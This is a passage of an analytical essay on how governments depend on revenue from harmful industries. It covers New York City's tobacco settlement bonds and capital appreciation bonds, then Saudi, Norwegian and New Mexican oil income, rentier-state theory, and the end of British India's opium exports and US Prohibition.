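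Smoking then declined faster than the new plan assumed, and TSASC faced default as early as fiscal year 2022. It replaced the bonds again in January 2017. The new bonds could withstand a 5.1% yearly fall in cigarette consumption, up from 3.7% for the earlier ones. The 2017 plan also depended on a consultancy's estimate that reservation shops had sold 54.2 million packs from outside manufacturers in 2015. Three months after the sale, an independent investigator put the number at 175 million. New York had given the companies a credit more than three times as large as TSASC had allowed for.

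TSASC drew on its reserve that December and in nearly every year afterward, until the money ran out in June 2025. Under a December 2024 agreement, the city's own 62.6% of the payments can go to bondholders until June 2028 whenever the pledged 37.4% falls short. The city projected that this would cost it about $12 million in fiscal year 2025. The New York City Comptroller recommends paying off the bonds with new borrowing unrelated to tobacco. Investors would then be repaid in full, although they had accepted the risk of losses in return for higher interest. The city would again own all its settlement payments, so it would lose more from each further fall in smoking.

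### Capital appreciation bonds

A capital appreciation bond pays nothing until it matures, often 40 years or more after the sale, whereas an ordinary bond pays interest every year. The unpaid interest is added to the debt and earns more interest. At 7.25% a year, $100 grows to about $1,640 in 40 years, and at 7.5% it grows to about $2,590 in 45 years. In 2007 Ohio sold $319 million of these bonds at those two rates. Ohio's issuer will owe a total of $6.6 billion when they come due in 2047 and 2052.

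ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, calculated in 2014 that nine states, three territories, the District of Columbia and several counties had raised about $3 billion from capital appreciation bonds and promised to pay $64 billion, around 21 times as much. In the worst deal, the issuer promised to pay 76 times the sum borrowed.

The governments had hoped to pay much less by repaying early. Most tobacco bonds have a "turbo" feature, under which any settlement money left after the scheduled payments goes toward repaying the debt early. If cigarette sales are lower than expected, these early repayments don't happen, and the balance keeps growing. Capital appreciation bonds are affected most because they are usually repaid last, as Cain (2017) explains in *U.S. State Tobacco Settlement Revenue Securitizations*. California's 2007 sale documents warned that its lowest-ranked bonds might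 never be repaid if cigarette consumption fell by 3.5% or 4% a year.

Taxpayers lose the pledged settlement money for as long as the debt lasts, because bondholders keep their claim to it even after a default. The $64 billion is a poor measure of that loss, since bondholders can collect only the pledged money and investors have long doubted that there will be enough of it. In May 2014 OppenheimerFunds, the largest owner, held bonds due to pay some $40 billion and valued them at about $700 million, or 1.8 cents on the dollar. The long wait for payment explains only part of the low price, because a payment certain to arrive in 35 years would be worth about 9 cents on the dollar at 7% interest.

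### What could default now

TSASC still has $878.7 million of bonds outstanding. About $428 million have ratings in the A range, $175 million have the lowest investment-grade rating, and $275 million had no rating when TSASC sold them. Cain cites a Bloomberg figure of $34 billion outstanding nationwide in May 2016. Repayments and refinancing have probably changed that total a good deal in the ten years since.

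Moody's warned in 2014 that up to 80% of the tobacco bonds it followed were likely to default. Cigarette sales were then falling by 3% to 3.5% a year, nearly twice as fast as many of the deals had assumed. According to NAAG, the whole American market has shrunk by an average of 7.7% a year since 2021, and shipments by the original manufacturers by about 10.5%. TSASC designed its 2017 bonds for a faster decline, but even they allowed for only 5.1% a year. Fitch, another rating agency, stopped rating tobacco settlement bonds in 2016 because it no longer thought the payments were predictable.

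There may be few defaults soon, no matter how bad the outlook is, because a missed turbo payment does not count as a default and a capital appreciation bond requires no payments before it matures. A capital appreciation bond that matures in 2052 can therefore be almost worthless for decades without defaulting. Some other bonds were safe from the start because the seller borrowed cautiously. South Carolina's 2008 issue had expected revenue of at least 2.5 times the debt payments, and the state repaid it on schedule in 2012.

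### Who loses when people smoke less

The settlement gave the states a financial stake in smoking before any of them sold a bond, and the contract for each sale determined how that stake changed. Johnson and colleagues quote the wording of California's January 2003 sale, which they consider typical. The state transferred its payments "without recourse", which means that bondholders cannot claim other money from the state if the payments fall short because cigarette sales decline.

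Suppose a government is due $100 million a year in settlement payments, and a measure to reduce smoking cuts them by 30%. The table shows who loses the $30 million under four arrangements. In the third, bondholders are due $60 million a year.

| Arrangement | Example | Government loses | Investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all its payments | Most states | $30 million | Nothing |
| Sells 29.2% of its payments | Washington, 2002 | $21.2 million | $8.8 million |
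| Sells everything, but gets what is left after debt payments | New York City, 1999 | $30 million | Nothing |
| Sells everything, and investors take it all until the bonds are repaid | Wisconsin, 2002 | Nothing at first | $30 million |

In its original deal, New York City sold all its rights to the settlement payments, and bondholders had no recourse to the city if the payments fell short. The city still bore almost all of the risk of an ordinary decline in smoking, because it received only what was left after bondholders were paid. If the payments fall from $100 million to $70 million, for example, bondholders still get their $60 million, while the city's remainder drops from $40 million to $10 million. Bondholders lose nothing unless the payments fall by more than 40%.

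When settlement payments fall under the Wisconsin arrangement, investors immediately get less of their money back early. The state is affected later, because it has to wait longer for the bonds to be repaid before it receives the payments again. If the debt grows so large that the payments never return to the state, it no longer has a direct financial stake in how many people smoke. Ohio's capital appreciation bonds, among the most criticised of these deals, may have come close to that. Richard Cordray, then Ohio's treasurer, argued in 2007 that by selling everything "we will have our money and we will shed the risk". When ProPublica later asked him about the shortfall, he still thought investors should take the loss.

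By 2013, 18 states and the District of Columbia had sold tobacco bonds. California, Illinois, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York, Ohio, Rhode Island, South Carolina, South Dakota and Wisconsin had each sold all of their settlement payments for the life of the bonds, some in stages. Alaska, Iowa, Louisiana, Michigan, Virginia and Washington had sold part of theirs. Washington sold 29.2% of its payments to a separate issuer, the Tobacco Settlement Authority. In 2014 investors had a claim on at least a third of all the settlement money, leaving governments with up to two-thirds.

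Contracts could also give a government a continuing interest in the settlement payments after it sold them. A seller can promise not to do anything that would weaken the payments behind its bonds, such as repealing its escrow law. TSASC's first contract would have held back the city's money if a court struck down New York's escrow law while manufacturers outside the settlement had more than 3% of the market. These terms gave the city a reason to want sales of cheap brands limited, but they did not commit it to keeping people smoking.

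Some governments later took risk back from bondholders. In 2014 New Jersey rescued two capital appreciation bonds that would have required $1.3 billion in 2041. The state got $92 million in cash for that year's budget and promised bondholders $406 million of settlement money that it would otherwise have received from 2017. Rating agencies lowered its credit rating anyway. New York City has also supported TSASC with a backup pledge since 2024. Before it signed that agreement, the city did not owe bondholders its 62.6%. A city that borrows every year may prefer to pay for a while rather than be associated with a default.

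Wisconsin reversed its sale. In 2002 it sold up to 30 years of payments for $1.275 billion after costs and reserves. Legislators had first planned to put more than half of the money in a permanent endowment, but they spent all of it within the two-year budget. The state bought the payments back under a later law and has received them again since the 2009–11 budget. This restored its financial stake in cigarette sales, which had shrunk for several years. The first $50 million each year goes to a fund for medical assistance, so part of that stake is now tied to health care for the poor.

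When a sale does pass the risk to investors, it turns some of the fiscal stake into a wealth stake. OppenheimerFunds had spread its capital appreciation bonds across at least 17 mutual funds. A national measure that cut smoking would have reduced the savings of people in those funds, many of whom probably did not know they owned tobacco debt.

### Did states that sold behave differently?

According to Cain, Haile suggested in 2009 that securitization, or selling the settlement payments, could reduce states' conflict of interest over tobacco money because bondholders, rather than the state, would benefit from higher cigarette sales. Sindelar and Falba had proposed securitization for the same purpose in *Health Affairs* in 2004.

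Johnson and colleagues used data on 46 states from 2002 to 2011 to test whether spending on tobacco control, meaning programmes to prevent smoking and help people quit, changed after states sold these bonds. Their model compared each state before and after it sold bonds, adjusting for changes common to all states in a given year and for factors such as settlement payments, income, unemployment and the expected budget balance. States that had sold bonds spent $5.98 million a year less on tobacco control, a statistically significant difference. The average state spent $13.2 million a year.

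The effect was no longer significant when measured as spending per resident. States that had sold spent an estimated 47 cents less per person, against an average of about $3.50, but the uncertainty range runs from roughly $1.51 less to 57 cents more. Cuts in a few large states could have produced much of the result in total dollars. The article's conclusion reports a significant negative effect without repeating the per-resident result, and Cain's summary of the article omits it too.

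Budget trouble could also explain both the bond sales and the low spending. Most states used their bond money to cover deficits, directly or by refinancing other debt. New Jersey raised $3.5 billion in 2002 and 2003, and according to David Rousseau, then a deputy treasurer, "basically burned it all in two years". The model adjusts for expected deficits and unemployment, but those are imperfect measures of how badly a legislature needed money.

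A shortage of money would better explain the result, which does not fit the simplest version of Haile's argument. That version predicts that states would do more against smoking after selling their stake. In the same model, each extra dollar of settlement payments was associated with about ten cents more in total spending on tobacco control. A state that had already spent its future payments had less money for everything, including helping smokers quit. Any conflict of interest would also remain where states still collected excise tax on every pack.

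Even before states sold the rights to their settlement payments, they spent little of the money on reducing smoking. From 2000 to 2005, they put 3.5% of it into tobacco control and 22.9% into budget shortfalls. In 2004, a bad year for state budgets, they put 44% into shortfalls.

### Appeal bonds and the settlement payments

Spending on anti-smoking programmes is only one way a stake might affect what a state does. The clearest case of officials acting on it is the brief that 37 attorneys general filed in 2003 over Philip Morris's $12 billion appeal bond in Illinois. (An appeal bond is security that a losing defendant provides so that it can appeal without first paying the judgment. It has nothing to do with the bonds that states sold to investors, though a missed payment would have threatened those too.)

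If selling payments reduces a state's stake, states that had sold should have cared less about the case. California fits this prediction, since it had sold 56.57% of the state government's payments two months before the verdict and did not sign the brief. But New York did not sign either, although it had not yet sold any of the state's own payments. Its first sale, worth $2.3 billion, was three months away, and a missed payment that April would have deterred buyers. Two states are too few to settle the question, but they give no clear sign that a state's exposure determined whether it signed.

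Many state legislatures dealt with the same threat more permanently by passing laws that cap appeal bonds. Some of these laws apply only to companies in the tobacco settlement and were passed for the stated purpose of protecting its payments. A cap makes it less likely that one huge verdict will interrupt the payments or push a manufacturer into bankruptcy. It also gives smokers who win in court less security if the company fails during the appeal. Business groups wanted caps for other industries too, so states might have passed some of them without any tobacco money, but that makes it harder to explain the laws that cover only the settlement companies. Those laws favoured cigarette makers in litigation, and the states benefited as long as the payments continued.

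## Oil income and the petrostate

Oil provided 55% of Saudi Arabia's government revenue in 2025, while tobacco provides less than 1% of Britain's and around 7% of China's. Saudi Arabia is a petrostate, a state that gets a large part of its public revenue from oil and gas. A lasting fall in world demand for oil would threaten its ability to pay teachers and soldiers. A government collects cigarette taxes from its own smokers, and its hospitals often treat their illnesses. An oil exporter earns most of its money from foreigners, and the carbon dioxide from the oil they burn warms every country, so the exporter collects much of the gain but suffers only a small part of the damage.

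### How oil money reaches the treasury

A resource rent is the income from a natural resource above the full cost of producing it, where that cost includes a normal return for investors. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and its full cost is $15, the rent is $55. Oil rents can be this large because the price has to cover the costs of the most expensive fields the world still needs, and oil from the cheapest fields sells for about the same price.

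Governments collect rent through royalties, profit taxes and national oil companies. A royalty is a share of the value of the oil, which the producer owes even if it makes no profit. Suppose a government charges a 15% royalty on the $70 barrel, taxes the remaining profit at 50%, and owns 80% of the company, which pays out all its after-tax profit as dividends. The government gets $10.50 in royalty, $22.25 in tax and $17.80 in dividends, a total of $50.55, or 92% of the rent.

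Saudi Arabia's terms for Aramco, its national oil company, resemble these, except that since 2020 the royalty has been 45% on the part of the price between $70 and $100 a barrel and 80% on the part above $100. Norway charges no royalty. It taxes oil profits at 78%, owns shares of many fields directly and holds two-thirds of the oil company Equinor.

Rent falls faster than the oil price because production costs stay the same. If the price in the example drops by 20%, to $56, the government's income per barrel drops by 25%. If the country also sells 10% fewer barrels, its oil income drops by about a third.

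A national oil company's profit can rise while the state's income falls, because profit that the company keeps or pays out later does not add to that year's budget. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026) reports that Aramco's profit rose by 34.2% in the first nine months of 2026, to $101.5 billion, while the government's oil revenue fell by 1.3%.

### The fiscal break-even price

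Analysts often summarise an exporter's need for oil money as its fiscal break-even price, the oil price at which its budget would balance. In a simple case where the state collects all the rent:

break-even price = cost per barrel + (spending − non-oil revenue) ÷ barrels sold

A government that spends $100 billion, raises $40 billion from other sources and sells a billion barrels of oil that cost $15 each to produce needs a price of $75 a barrel to balance its budget. If it spends another $10 billion, it needs $85. If it keeps its spending the same but sells 15% fewer barrels, it needs almost $86.

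In late 2025, MUFG Research put Saudi Arabia's break-even price, the oil price at which its budget balances, at $92.30, when oil was selling for less than $70. The kingdom could borrow, so it did not run out of money. A break-even price depends on what a government has chosen to spend, and the government can postpone some of that spending. Benjamin Young of the rating agency S&P makes this point in *Fiscal breakeven oil prices seen as key differentiator in GCC outlook* (Alagos, 2026), and adds that Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hold enough financial assets to absorb a sharp fall in revenue. The measure also leaves out anything a state spends through companies and funds outside its budget.

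Another measure is the budget deficit excluding oil revenue and interest payments, which the IMF (2026) projects will equal 22.2% of Saudi Arabia's non-oil economy in 2026. This deficit is a better guide to how much revenue the government would eventually have to replace, since it does not change every time the oil price does.

### Saudi Arabia

Non-oil revenue made up 7% of the Saudi government's total revenue in 2011, 27% in 2015 and about 45% in 2025, according to the business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مستويات قياسية للإيرادات غير النفطية تعيد هيكلة دخل السعودية* (2026). The government introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15% in 2020. But the share also rises when oil revenue falls. It went from 40% to 45% between 2024 and 2025, although non-oil revenue grew by only 1%.

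The 2025 budget gives a rough test of how quickly Saudi Arabia can replace oil money. Oil revenue fell by SR150 billion ($40 billion), or 20%, according to the Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Quarterly Budget Performance Report Q4 of FY 2025*. Non-oil revenue rose by SR2.8 billion, replacing about 2% of the loss. If oil provides 60% of revenue, oil revenue falls by 20% and 2% of the loss is replaced, the exposure formula gives a loss of 11.8% of total revenue. The actual fall was 12%. The government spent slightly more than the year before and borrowed SR277 billion, although it had planned a deficit of SR101 billion.

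If a lasting fall in demand cut oil revenue by 30% from its 2025 level, the government would lose SR182 billion a year, or 16% of all revenue. That is more than it spent on investment in 2025. Pay would be much harder to cut than investment. The state paid its employees SR575 billion, more than it raised from everything other than oil.

The Saudi government's reserve of SR399 billion would cover the loss for a little over two years, and its debt is only about 32% of GDP, so it could also borrow. The Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund, had more than $900 billion in 2024, but much of it is in domestic projects and in Aramco shares, which would lose value just when the state needed to sell them. Even without a fall in demand, debt could pass the government's ceiling of 40% of GDP before 2030 if growth does not pick up, according to *Saudi Arabia sees deeper budget deficits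 ahead* (Martin, 2026).

One estimate of how much the Saudi budget depends on oil output looks too high. Jihad Azour, the IMF's regional director, said in October 2025 that each extra million barrels a day improves the budget balance by 3.2% of GDP (Abu Omar and Bercetche, 2025, *Saudi fiscal outlook hinges on oil price recovery, production growth, IMF says*). At $70 a barrel, a million barrels a day sells for about $26 billion a year, which is 2.1% of a $1.2 trillion economy, and not all of that goes to the state.

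### What the 2026 war did to oil income

The Iran war, which began at the end of February 2026, closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Saudi Arabia could still send some of its oil by pipeline to the Red Sea. Saudi production averaged 7.9 million barrels a day in the first nine months of the year, down from 9.3 million, according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026). A producer selling 15% less oil needs a price about 18% higher to earn the same amount. Oil averaged $88.70 a barrel, up from less than $70 the previous autumn.

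The Saudi government expects its total revenue in 2026 to be 3.7% above budget. It also expects to spend 9.4% more than budgeted, with the extra going to food stockpiles, support for public service companies and the military. It therefore expects a deficit of SR245 billion instead of the budgeted SR165 billion. It is still borrowing heavily even with oil near $89 a barrel.

Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil revenue appears to vary considerably from quarter to quarter. Oil brought in SR185 billion in the second quarter of 2026 but about SR116 billion in the third, when non-oil revenue exceeded it for the first time since 2020, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Growth in Non-Oil Revenue Bolsters Saudi Budget Resilience* (2026). Yet Al-Eqtisadiah puts oil's share of revenue for the whole year at 55%, the same as in 2025. That would require about SR209 billion in oil revenue in the fourth quarter,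 well above any quarter of 2025. Saudi officials also say the non-oil economy has reached a record 57.7% of GDP, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026), but a war that cuts oil output raises that percentage even if the non-oil economy doesn't grow.

Some of the kingdom's neighbours had no way around the strait. Before the war, Kuwait's finance minister presented a draft budget for 2026–27 in which oil provided KD12.8 billion of KD16.3 billion in revenue, or 79%, according to Zawya. The IMF expected the economies of five of the eight oil exporters affected by the conflict to shrink in 2026, and it cut its forecast most for Qatar, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia has strong financial buffers to confront Iran war impact*. Oman, whose coast lies outside the strait, suffered relatively little.

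The war is a poor guide to how climate policy would affect oil income. It restricted supply, so higher prices made up for much of the lost volume. A successful effort to burn less oil would lower both the price and the volume sold. A petrostate may therefore welcome limits on production, especially other countries' production. OPEC, the exporters' organisation, exists largely to agree on such limits. A petrostate has much more reason to oppose electric cars, which reduce demand for oil. Similarly, a finance ministry may like a cigarette tax but not a limit on nicotine.

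### Norway and New Mexico

Norway's petroleum income was close to NOK 700 billion in 2024, around 30% of state revenue. The government puts all of it into a savings fund that invests only abroad. Under a 2001 rule, the government should, over time, withdraw no more than the fund's expected real return, now 3% a year. The fund held about NOK 19.7 trillion ($1.7 trillion) at the end of 2024, and withdrawals pay for about a quarter of the budget.

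This arrangement greatly delays the cost of losing oil income. If petroleum income fell permanently by 30%, Norway would save NOK 210 billion less each year. At a 3% withdrawal rate, each year's shortfall would reduce every later annual budget by NOK 6.3 billion. After ten years, the annual loss would be about NOK 63 billion, or roughly 3% of a NOK 2 trillion budget, not counting the returns the missing savings would have earned. Saudi Arabia's loss in the first year, relative to its revenue, would be five times as large as Norway's after ten years.

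Norway has exchanged much of its fiscal stake in oil for a wealth stake in other industries. About 70% of its sovereign wealth fund is in shares, so a 10% fall in global stock markets would cost the fund around NOK 1.4 trillion, more than six times the yearly loss in the oil example. Norway also keeps a growth stake in oil and gas, which support roughly 200,000 jobs in a country of 5.6 million people.

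New Mexico, the second-largest oil producer among US states, falls between the other two. Oil and gas have directly provided more than a third of the state's general fund in recent years, through taxes on production, royalties from state land and a share of the royalties from federal land. A 30% fall in that income would cut the state's general revenue by about 10% if nothing replaced it. Unlike Saudi Arabia, New Mexico cannot borrow every year to cover ordinary spending.

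New Mexico puts much of its revenue from boom years into permanent funds, which passed $50 billion in 2024, several times the state's annual budget. But it has also made new spending commitments, including free child care for families of any income from November 2025. The largest fund pays out a percentage of its average value over five years, mostly to schools, so a fall in oil income would reduce these payments gradually.

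Neither Norway nor New Mexico exports through Hormuz, so both gained from the high prices of 2026 without losing production to the closure. New Mexico has less control than Norway over its future income, because much of its oil lies under federal land. The federal government decides whether to offer new leases there, and if it stopped, New Mexico would lose a far larger share of its revenue than the federal government would.

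### Rentier-state theory

A rentier state lives mainly on rents, so it has little need to tax its citizens. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987), a collection of essays on Arab countries. In Beblawi's account, the rent comes from abroad, only a few people help produce it, and the government receives most of it. Everyone else only distributes or spends it. Luciani contrasted "production states", which have to tax a domestic economy and therefore need it to grow, with "allocation states", which mainly distribute money from outside. He put the dividing line at about 40% of revenue coming from outside. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait are still above that line, and Norway is below it.

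The political argument is that a government that does not tax people gives them less reason to demand a say in how it spends, the reverse of "no taxation without representation". It can also buy support with jobs, subsidies and services. Luciani added that an unhappy citizen of an allocation state does better by seeking a larger personal share than by joining others to change the system. Some writers now apply this reasoning to AI, which could give a state income that depends on the work of few of its citizens.

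Saudi Arabia fits much of this theory. Taxes on income and profits brought in 3% of government revenue in 2025, while pay for state employees took 41% of spending. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. The recent tax rises fit less well, because the government has collected far more from residents since 2015 without giving them an elected national parliament. Supporters of the theory can answer that taxes on goods are less visible than an income tax, and that some of the new money comes from a levy on foreign workers.

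Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) is the best-known statistical test. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, measuring oil dependence by fuel exports as a share of GDP and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. He adjusted for income, earlier levels of democracy, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Heavier dependence on oil predicted less democracy five years later. For a country as dependent as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola, the difference was about 1.5 points. Ross found some support for the rentier explanation and for two others, that oil money pays for repression and that growth based on oil may not bring the education and varied jobs that help people organise.

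Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in many ways that a model cannot fully measure. Bad government may also cause dependence on oil by making a country's other industries fail. They assembled records going back to the nineteenth century for some countries and examined whether each country became less democratic as its oil income grew. They found no general tendency for this to happen, and some signs of the opposite.

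Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the rent from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or imposed much tougher terms on the companies. A long historical average therefore includes decades when countries had oil but their governments received little of the money. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and let the effect of oil change around 1980, oil appeared to hinder democracy in the later period.

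Choosing a turning point after seeing the data is risky, because some date will often give the desired result. Here the nationalisations provide an independent reason for the choice, and the rentier argument is about money that governments receive, so Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument. Their result fits the claim that oil money helps existing autocrats stay in power, but it does not show that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Norway, for example, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

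### Does oil income weaken climate policy?

A less democratic government does not necessarily protect oil. The evidence on how oil income affects climate policy is thinner, and it supports the direction of the effect more firmly than its size.

Petrol prices are a good measure of a government's climate policy in practice, because it can sign a climate treaty while keeping fuel cheap. In *Global progress and backsliding on gasoline taxes and subsidies* (2017), Ross, Chad Hazlett and Paasha Mahdavi compared monthly pump prices with the cost of supplying the fuel in almost every country from 2003 to 2015. They counted a price above cost as a net tax and a price below it as a subsidy. Taxes rose in 83 countries and fell in 46, but the average tax on the world's petrol fell by 13.3% because consumption grew faster where taxes were low. Most large, lasting subsidies are in oil-exporting countries.

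Cheap petrol is weak evidence of a fiscal stake, however, because the government loses money by selling oil at home that it could export for more. The rentier theory explains the subsidy better, as a way of sharing the rent with citizens. A shortage of money can even lead a government to cut subsidies. MEED reports that Saudi Arabia's 2027 budget cuts utility subsidies, which helps to offset a 31% rise in the cost of its debt.

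*The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (2020), by Vegard Tørstad, Håkon Sælen and Live Standal Bøyum, compared the ambition of national pledges under the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Democracies and countries vulnerable to climate change pledged more, while countries with larger economies or higher coal rents pledged less. Coal supports many jobs but seldom pays for a large part of a national budget, so the coal result may owe more to governments' stake in economic growth than to their stake in revenue.

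The effects of oil and democracy are especially hard to separate in such comparisons. If democracies promise more for reasons unrelated to oil, researchers have to adjust for democracy, or they will wrongly attribute the difference to oil. But if oil money also keeps autocrats in power, the same adjustment removes part of oil's effect from the estimate. Income causes a similar problem, because oil makes countries richer, and richer countries can better afford clean energy.

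The UN climate negotiations provide more direct evidence of motive. Joanna Depledge's *Striving for No* (2008) describes how Saudi Arabia slowed the talks by raising procedural objections and demanding to be compensated for lost oil income. The 1992 climate convention had already listed countries "highly dependent on income" from fossil fuels among those whose concerns deserve attention. In December 2023, during the Dubai climate conference, OPEC's secretary general wrote to member governments urging them to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels rather than emissions, and warned that their people's prosperity was at risk.

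The letter gave an economic reason in writing before the decision was made, as the attorneys general did in the Philip Morris case. It did not prevent the conference, chaired by the United Arab Emirates, from calling for a transition away from fossil fuels a few days later. Saudi Arabia did not block the agreement. The text set no limit on any country's production, so exporters gave up little by accepting it.

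Norway's climate policy is harder to explain by dependence on oil revenue. The country introduced a carbon tax in 1991, before almost any other, and applied it to its offshore platforms. It supports ambitious climate agreements and has paid Brazil to protect its forests. But it also keeps offering new exploration licences, and burning the oil and gas it exports releases roughly ten times as much carbon dioxide as the country emits at home.

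Norway's carbon tax is compatible with its interest in oil money. The country exports nearly all of its oil, so taxing its own drivers raises revenue and barely affects sales. Limiting production would be a stronger test of that interest. Denmark decided in 2020 to end its much smaller output by 2050, but Norway has refused to set a limit, even though its savings fund would spread the budget loss over decades. Concern for jobs probably explains this refusal better than revenue does. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, parliament gave oil companies temporary tax relief to keep investment going, giving up some revenue at first to protect employment.

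Norwegian governments also argue that other producers would replace any oil and gas Norway left in the ground. Those producers would replace only some of it, because lower supply raises the world price and some buyers respond by using less. Taran Fæhn and colleagues estimated the size of this effect in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (2017) and found that the cheapest way for Norway to cut global emissions would be to get most of the reduction from producing less oil rather than burning less at home.

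## Governments that gave up the revenue

Several governments have shut down, or tried to shut down, harmful industries they depended on for much of their revenue, so dependence does not always prevent restraint. Britain wound down India's opium exports to China, the United States banned alcohol, and the Soviet Union cut its official alcohol sales by two-thirds. Denmark set an end date for its oil and gas industry, which Norway has refused to do. The United States and the Soviet Union later went back to collecting revenue from alcohol.

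### Opium from British India

The government of British India sold opium from its own monopoly at auctions in Calcutta and charged merchants a fee on each chest they shipped from western India through Bombay. Most of the opium went to China. Exports peaked at 94,835 chests in 1879–80, according to Richard Newman's *India and the Anglo-Chinese Opium Agreements, 1907–14* (1989). In 1901–05, when Chinese farmers were growing much more of their own, China took an average of 51,000 chests a year.

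In 1906–07 the Indian government made a net £3.7 million from opium. Its total revenue was around £75 million, so opium provided roughly 5%, less than half its share in 1880. Britain had defended the trade in the 1890s, when a royal commission concluded that it should continue.

In May 1906 the House of Commons declared the opium trade between India and China "morally indefensible". In September the Chinese government ordered the gradual suppression of opium growing and smoking in China, and it asked Britain to end exports from India. Under a 1907 agreement between the two governments, India would cut its exports by 5,100 chests a year, ending them after ten years. The first three years were a trial, and China had to reduce its own production at the same rate.

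*Opium, the British Empire and the Beginnings of an International Drugs Control* (Gibbon, 2014) uses the Indian government's secret notes to study how its officials reacted. William Meyer, the financial secretary, wrote, "We could not possibly assent to immediate stoppage of the whole opium trade." China also wanted to double its duty on Indian opium, and Meyer suspected it of trying to move the revenue "from our coffers to theirs". Other officials doubted that China could suppress the habit, since Britain had failed to do so in Burma after years of trying. Gibbon concludes that the British were no longer trying to defend their income from exports to China. The notes support this on the decision to end the trade, but Meyer's insistence on a gradual end suggests that revenue still affected the pace.

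The gradual timetable was profitable at first. According to Hansard (1911), the record of British parliamentary debates, India's net opium revenue rose to £4.6 million in 1908–09, the first full year of cuts, and was still £4.4 million the year after. Edwin Montagu, the junior minister for India, explained that limiting supply had raised prices and reduced the government's costs. OPEC's members gain from production cuts in the same way. India's gain could not last, because each further cut in exports required a larger price rise to keep income the same. The price has to be 11% higher after a 10% cut, 43% higher after a 30% cut, which India's timetable reached in three years, and ten times as high after a 90% cut.

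Nobody had arranged to replace the revenue lost in the later years. In 1907 an MP asked how Britain might compensate India, and John Morley, the minister responsible for India, replied that it was too early to forecast the effect on revenue, according to Hansard's *Decrease of Indian Opium Exports*. In 1911 another MP asked who would "make good to the Indian taxpayer this loss of revenue", as Hansard records. Britain's Parliament had called for an end to the trade, and London could agree to the loss partly because Indian taxpayers, who had no vote in British elections, would have to cover it. Gibbon also cites the political scientist M. Emdad-ul Haq, who argued that the Indian government tried to make up for lost exports by selling more opium at home, though Gibbon thinks this argument puts too much weight on money.

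A second agreement (FCDO, 1911) acknowledged China's "pronounced success" in reducing opium production and continued the cuts until 1917. India stopped selling opium for the Chinese market in 1913, four years early, and never legally resumed.

China gave up more revenue than India did when it banned opium. Its central and provincial governments had been collecting about £6 million a year from the drug, mostly from the home-grown crop. The ban did not survive the fall of the imperial dynasty in 1912, after which provincial warlords went back to taxing opium to pay their armies.

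### Prohibition and the American income tax

For several decades before the First World War, liquor taxes provided about a third of US federal revenue. Only customs duties raised more. In their 1994 law article *The Price of Prohibition*, Boudreaux and Pritchard argue that Congress could not afford to ban alcohol until it had another source of revenue.

American temperance campaigners had wanted a ban on alcohol since the mid-nineteenth century. The modern income tax began in 1913 and raised little until Congress increased it sharply to pay for the First World War. Income taxes supplied about 16% of federal revenue in 1916, twice that share in 1917 and almost two-thirds in 1918. The largest increase became law in October 1917, and Congress expected it to raise $2.5 billion a year. Two months later Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol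 from January 1920. Liquor taxes and customs duties together had raised only $510 million in 1917, so by the time Congress voted for the amendment, it had already approved far more new revenue than it stood to lose.

Prohibitionists realised that they needed an income tax to get a ban, according to the Tax Foundation's *How Taxes Enabled Alcohol Prohibition*. The war also helped them, because most brewers were of German descent and the Anti-Saloon League portrayed drinking as anti-American. The income tax removed an obstacle to Prohibition but did not create the demand for it.

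The Depression took away much of the replacement revenue. Income tax receipts fell by 60% between 1930 and 1933, after adjusting for falling prices, and total federal receipts fell by 37%. *One Good Outcome of the Great Depression* (Boudreaux, 2023) puts the drop in income tax at nearly 70%, apparently without that adjustment. The Democratic platform of 1932 called for repeal of Prohibition "to provide therefrom a proper and needed revenue". Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and the states ratified it that December. Liquor taxes rose from 2% of federal revenue in 1933 to 9% in 1934 and 13% in 1936.

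Boudreaux and Pritchard quote a leader of the repeal effort in the House of Representatives, who admitted in 1934 that without the revenue argument "we would not have had repeal for at least ten years". The remark implies that the lost revenue affected when repeal came more than whether it came.

Boudreaux and Pritchard question the usual explanation for the repeal of Prohibition, which is that the ban failed because millions of people ignored it and the government lacked the resources to stop them. They argue that legislators often leave unpopular laws in place without enforcing them, as many American states did with laws against adultery. They also point out that few people called for outright repeal before 1930.

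Yet organised opposition to Prohibition was growing before income tax receipts began to fall sharply in 1931. In 1929 Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican who had once supported Prohibition, founded a women's organisation for repeal. By 1931 it had three times as many members as the Woman's Christian Temperance Union had ever had, according to the Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States*.

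Voters elected the state conventions that ratified repeal, and nearly three-quarters of voters backed delegates who favoured it. Congress's need for money cannot explain those votes, although some voters may have hoped liquor taxes would keep their income taxes down. Labour leaders and rich industrialists such as the du Ponts supported repeal partly for that reason.

Repeal had other benefits too. Vitaliano (2015), in *Repeal Of Prohibition*, estimated that repeal was worth a net $432 million a year to American society in 1934–37, or about 0.33% of GDP, after subtracting the cost of more drink-related car accidents. The gains included tax revenue, the value that drinkers placed on legal alcohol, and a reduction in criminal violence. Revenue probably explains when Congress acted, in 1917 and 1933, better than why so many people wanted it to act.

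### The Soviet campaign against alcohol

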